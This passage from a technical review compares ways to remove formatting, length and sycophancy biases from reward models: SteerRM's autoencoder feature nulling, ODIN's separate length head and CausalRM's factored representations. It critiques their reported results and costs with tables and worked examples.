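The sycophancy edit also probably does not mainly concern agreement. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy as the most important cue on RM-Bench Hard, where the answers differ in correctness, length and formatting and the user offers no opinion to agree with. On its own, the sycophancy edit raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 11.0 points on RM-Bench Hard and 11.5 on Arena-StyleConflict, but by only 3.1 on JudgeBiasBench. The sycophancy direction probably includes a good deal of length,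 formatting or tone. Running Fein and colleagues' questions on the edited models, with the user right in some and wrong in others, would show how much of the direction is agreement and whether the models still reward agreeing with a user who is right.

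## Can a cue be suppressed earlier in the network, or kept out in training?

Both approaches work to some extent. Switching off ten formatting features in the early layers of six reward models raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split by 7.3 points on average, and barely changed accuracy when both answers had the same style. Training methods can also weaken a cue, and one of them can do so without anyone identifying the cue first. But researchers have tested the two approaches on different models and benchmarks, so it is unclear which works better.

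### How SteerRM finds formatting features

SteerRM edits a trained reward model's internal states without changing its weights. To find which features respond to formatting, Sun and colleagues built pairs of texts that differ only in formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write a question and a Markdown answer, then copy the answer word for word without the Markdown symbols. After filtering, they kept 500 pairs, split evenly between code, maths, reasoning and chat.

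They ran each reward model on both versions and passed its states through sparse autoencoders from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Each layer's autoencoder has 131,072 features. For every feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens except special ones and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They then ranked the features by

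score = μ / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the average difference over the 500 pairs and σ is its standard deviation, both rescaled from 0 to 1 across all features. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A feature with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2 scores about 3, while one with μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.9 scores about 1. The ranking therefore favours features that respond consistently to Markdown over those that respond strongly but erratically. SteerRM keeps the ten highest-scoring features across all the layers it searches.

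When the reward model scores a new response, SteerRM intervenes at each layer that contains a selected feature. It rewrites each content token's state as a sum of features, sets the selected features to zero, and passes the rebuilt state to the next layer. It does not edit special tokens, including the end-of-turn token. If the model reads the score from the end-of-turn token, the edit can affect the score only through attention in later layers, and any formatting information already in that token's state remains.

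Rebuilding a state also discards whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the layers SteerRM uses, this loss alone moved the original Skywork model's score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer. The loss probably doesn't explain the improvement, though. When Sun and colleagues chose the features from only 100 pairs, the edit still rebuilt states, but Hard accuracy rose by 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 with 500 pairs.

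That comparison also undermines their view that 100 pairs are enough. The two sets shared six of their ten features. A set chosen from 1,000 pairs shared nine with the default set and gained 6.8 points, so the size of the improvement seems to depend on a few features.

### Why accuracy on Easy should fall

The table shows how SteerRM changed each model's RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
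|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B (original) | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| QRM Llama 8B | −6.7 | −2.2 | +7.4 | −0.4 |
| URM Llama 8B | −5.6 | −0.7 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B, from base model | −4.2 | −1.5 | +3.4 | −0.7 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −3.6 | −0.7 | +6.3 | +0.7 |
| Tulu-3 8B | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| Mean | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.4 |

Accuracy on Easy should fall when a shortcut is removed, as it does here. Suppose a reward model gives the showier answer a bonus of 1 point, and that on content alone the correct answer leads by 2, 0.5 and −0.5 points in three pairs. On Normal, where neither answer gets an advantage, the model ranks two of the three pairs correctly. On Easy, the correct answer gets the bonus, so the leads become 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the model ranks all three pairs correctly. On Hard, the wrong answer gets the bonus, and the model ranks only the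 first pair correctly. Without the bonus, the model would rank two of the three pairs correctly on every split, losing on Easy the pair it had ranked correctly only because of the formatting.

Removing all sensitivity to style should therefore bring accuracy on Easy and Hard together, close to accuracy on Normal. SteerRM reduced the average gap between Easy and Hard from 41.9 to 29.5 points, about 30%. Length probably explains some of the remaining gap, because the edit targets only Markdown. Suppressing more features brought the Skywork model's accuracies on the three splits closer together, and its overall accuracy peaked at about 72% with 30 features suppressed.

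The method also worked on a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders made for that model. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on Hard, fell by 4.3 on Easy and hardly changed on Normal. In a test of another cue, suppressing politeness features raised the Skywork model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.0% on pairs whose wrong answers had added polite phrases. This result is less convincing, because the gain is ten pairs out of 200 and a model that penalised politeness would also gain.

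For Markdown, developers could use a simpler method that Sun and colleagues do not test, which is to strip the symbols from every response before scoring it, as GPT-4.1 mini did to make the pairs. This would remove the cue completely without an autoencoder, but it would also remove formatting that helps readers, such as the boundaries of a code block.

### Does the edit need a sparse dictionary?

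Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a method that has no autoencoder. It computes the average difference d between the Markdown and plain states at each target layer, then subtracts that vector from the states whenever the model scores a response:

h′ = h − d

Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to random guessing. The Skywork model's accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy and rose to 81.5% on Hard, so it now strongly preferred the plainer answer. Its accuracy on Normal fell to 54.0%, so it had also lost most of its ability to judge content. Sun and colleagues conclude that an edit needs a sparse dictionary to work.

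The comparison does not support such a broad claim, because subtracting a fixed vector is different from nulling. Nulling removes more from a state with a larger component along the direction, while subtraction removes the same amount from every response. A response without any Markdown therefore ends up with less of the "Markdown" component than plain text normally has. At the final layer, subtraction would not change any ranking, because every score would fall by the same amount, w·d. It can change rankings only when applied at an earlier layer, because later layers then process states that differ from those they normally receive.

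Repeating the subtraction at several layers makes this worse, because the residual stream is a running sum and the average difference at layer 5 already includes most of the difference at layer 4. If Markdown adds a vector v in the first layer and later layers don't change it, subtracting the average difference at ten layers removes v ten times.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether editing only layer 12, with or without a sparse autoencoder, can restore correct choices that two Skywork-V2 models had been made to reverse. The models reversed their choices after both responses were reworded, or after a warning was added to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The comparison used two datasets, for eight tests in total.

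Editing the raw state changed RewardBench 2 accuracy by no more than 2 points in four tests, but lowered it by 10 to 66 points in the other four. Suppressing dictionary features restored more of the reversed choices than editing the raw state did in all eight tests. It also lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy every time, by about 6 points on the Llama model and 23 to 25 points on the Qwen model.

A third method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained a small layer to compute a score correction from the features, without changing the states. RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the original. The correction restored 81% to 95% of the choices that the added phrases had reversed, but only 21% to 59% of those reversed by rewording. The higher figures may overstate how well the correction works, because the warning was always on the better response and the layer could have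 learned to raise the score of any response with a warning.

### Using one model's features on another

All six Llama-based reward models work with the same autoencoders, so a feature found in one can be switched off in another. Sun and colleagues applied the ten features chosen for the Skywork model to the other five.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
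| QRM Llama 8B | 75.9 | 70.0 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 67.3 |
| URM Llama 8B | 72.7 | 72.6 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B, from base model | 72.4 | 70.1 | 52.3 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 75.9 | 75.7 | 52.0 | 70.1 | 67.9 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 60.0 |

Hard accuracy rose in all five models, but overall accuracy fell in four. Tulu did worst. Its Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, but its Easy accuracy fell by 37.7 and ended up below Hard, so the edit had reversed its preference for showier answers. Its Normal accuracy fell by 10.4 points, which the loss of a style shortcut can't explain, because both answers in that split have the same style. When the features were chosen for Tulu itself, Normal accuracy had fallen by only 0.2 points.

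The same ten features lowered Easy accuracy by 5.0 points on the Skywork model and by 11 to 38 points on the others. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models represent formatting in the same way but rely on it to different degrees. Developers who borrow features from another model would therefore need to test them on their own model.

Sun and colleagues also take the transfer as evidence that formatting bias comes from the models' shared architecture. Shared pretraining is a better explanation, because all six models descend from Llama 3.1 8B and started with much the same weights. There would be no reason to expect two separately pretrained networks with the same architecture to use the same directions. Two of the five targets are even more closely related to this Skywork model, since URM started from it and QRM from its next version.

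### Does formatting sit in the first few layers?

Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders reconstruct the reward model's states much less accurately in later layers. Most of the 100 highest-ranked features are in layers 1 to 3, and they conclude that reward models encode formatting bias in their shallow layers. Their search could not have found formatting features after layer 9.

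They suggest that reward training changed the later layers so much that autoencoders made for the base model no longer fit. This is doubtful, because they report in their appendix that reconstruction error and the number of active features on the reward model closely match those on the base model. If so, the autoencoders do badly in later layers even without reward training. Part of the rise in error may come from larger state vectors, since squared error grows with their size.

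The ranking formula may also favour early layers. One feature that Sun and colleagues print, in layer 0, is active on any double asterisks, even those that don't mark bold text. It responds to the symbol itself, so its response should vary little with the subject. A later feature for "well-organised answer" would also depend on the content, so it would have a higher σ and rank lower.

The first layers unsurprisingly represent Markdown symbols, which are part of the input. The results show where an edit can suppress formatting before the network mixes it with other information, but not where formatting affects the verdict. The late rise of the score gap in the Skywork model suggests that this could happen much later.

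### Giving length its own head

Developers can instead try to separate a cue from quality while the reward model is learning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the usual Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of the two heads' scores, r_Q + r_L. A second loss uses their correlations with the number of tokens in the response:

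length loss = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

The second loss falls as the quality score becomes less correlated with length and the length score more correlated with it. A third loss pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle. After training, developers discard the length head and use only the quality head's score, r_Q. This method also trains the layers below the heads, which editing a finished head does not, so the network can learn to represent length and quality separately in its final state.

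Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained the model from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The results are less favourable when the test pairs are split by which response was longer.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred response is longer | Accuracy when the rejected response is longer |
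|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN still picked the wrong response more often than not when that response was longer. This is possible because the correlation between length and score is computed across different prompts. Suppose responses of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 1.5 and 2.5, and responses of 300 and 400 words to another score 1 and 2. The correlation across all four is zero, but the longer response wins both comparisons. ODIN's length loss has the same weakness because it computes the correlation separately for the preferred and the rejected responses in a batch, and so mostly compares answers to different prompts. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate if the longer response is often better for other reasons.

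The policies provide stronger evidence. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with each reward model and compared the best ones at similar response lengths, so a policy couldn't win just by writing more. GPT-4 rated ODIN's best policies higher at every average length from 210 tokens up, and this held for two training algorithms. Eight students also preferred ODIN's policies when they rated responses to 60 prompts per comparison.

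### Separating cues without naming them

ODIN works only for a cue that developers can measure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CausalRM, which tries to separate quality from spurious cues without a list of those cues. It converts the final state into two shorter vectors, a "causal" one with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" one with 512. The reward head uses only the causal vector.

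Three other parts shape the vectors during training. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original state from both vectors, which discourages the network from discarding information. A penalty limits how much information each vector carries. A second linear head, the adversary, is trained to predict the preferred response from the non-causal vector, while the network is trained to make that prediction fail.

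None of these parts affects the form of the finished score. When CausalRM scores a response, the causal vector is a linear function of the state, Ah + a, and the reward head is also linear, with weights g:

r = g·(Ah + a) = (Aᵀg)·h + constant

This is an ordinary reward model with the reward direction Aᵀg, so any benefit must come from how training changed the network and that direction. Developers could still use attribution or nulling on the trained model.

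To test CausalRM, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" as a cue to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the HH-RLHF training pairs. A rule that picks the response with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right for 80% of these pairs. A standard reward model trained without the phrase reaches only 70.6% test accuracy, so training would tend to favor the shortcut. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared in 30% of the preferred responses and 30% of the rejected ones.

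| Reward model | HH-RLHF, no planted phrase | HH-RLHF, planted phrase | Four other datasets, planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM, which compresses the state without splitting it | 70.8% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN, adapted to target the phrase | – | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

CausalRM lost 1.7 points on HH-RLHF, compared with 11.4 for the standard model. This shows that CausalRM resists a fixed opening phrase, a much simpler cue than agreement with the user, which nulling handled badly. Yang and colleagues describe this as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't agree with any opinion of the user's.

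It is also not obvious why the method resists the phrase. The phrase predicts preferences in the training data, so the adversary's loss pushes it out of the non-causal vector and the Bradley-Terry loss pulls it into the causal one, which is the opposite of the intended separation. The limits on information may matter more than the adversary. Removing them lowered accuracy on the HH-RLHF pairs with the planted phrase from 70.6% to 46.0%, while removing the adversary lowered it only to 67.3%.

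Yang and colleagues prove that a method of this kind can isolate the true causes of a preference, but the proof needs data from several environments in which the spurious cues vary. It also assumes that the causal vector has the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's training loss uses no information about environments, so nothing enforces that assumption.

A test on maths solutions gives better evidence that CausalRM responds to correctness. Yang and colleagues replaced only the final answer in each solution. When a wrong answer replaced a correct one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. When a correct answer replaced a wrong one, the score rose in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. The second result is useful because the working no longer matched the answer, so a model that rewarded only consistency would not have given a higher score.

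### Cost and evidence compared with editing

| Method | What developers need | Extra training | Extra cost of scoring | Must they name the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nulling at the head | Examples with and without the cue | None | None | Yes |
| SteerRM | Pairs that differ only in the cue, and autoencoders for the base model | None | About 10–15% | Yes |
| ODIN | Preference pairs and a way to measure the cue | Full training with extra losses | None | Yes |
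| CausalRM | Preference pairs | Full training, about 5% longer than usual | Almost none | No |

CausalRM adds little training time for developers who are going to train a reward model anyway. Training a 7-billion-parameter version on maths took 6.5 hours on eight GPUs, against 6.2 for a standard model. But if developers already have a reward model, retraining it takes far longer than editing it with SteerRM, which finds its features in a few minutes. They can also undo the edit if it does harm.

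The evidence doesn't show whether edits or training methods remove cues better. BiasReducer's edits to the head beat two kinds of fine-tuning on average, but both continued training a finished model, and neither was ODIN or CausalRM. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with other training methods but not with edits.

Evidence from trained policies supports both approaches. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of maths problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with a standard reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an edited reward model and with the unedited one. Responses averaged 285 words with the edited model and 331 with the unedited one, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the shorter responses slightly higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). A Llama policy's responses also became shorter, with no change in quality. Sun and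 colleagues tested SteerRM only on fixed pairs of responses, so it is unknown whether a policy trained on its scores would use less formatting or write better answers.
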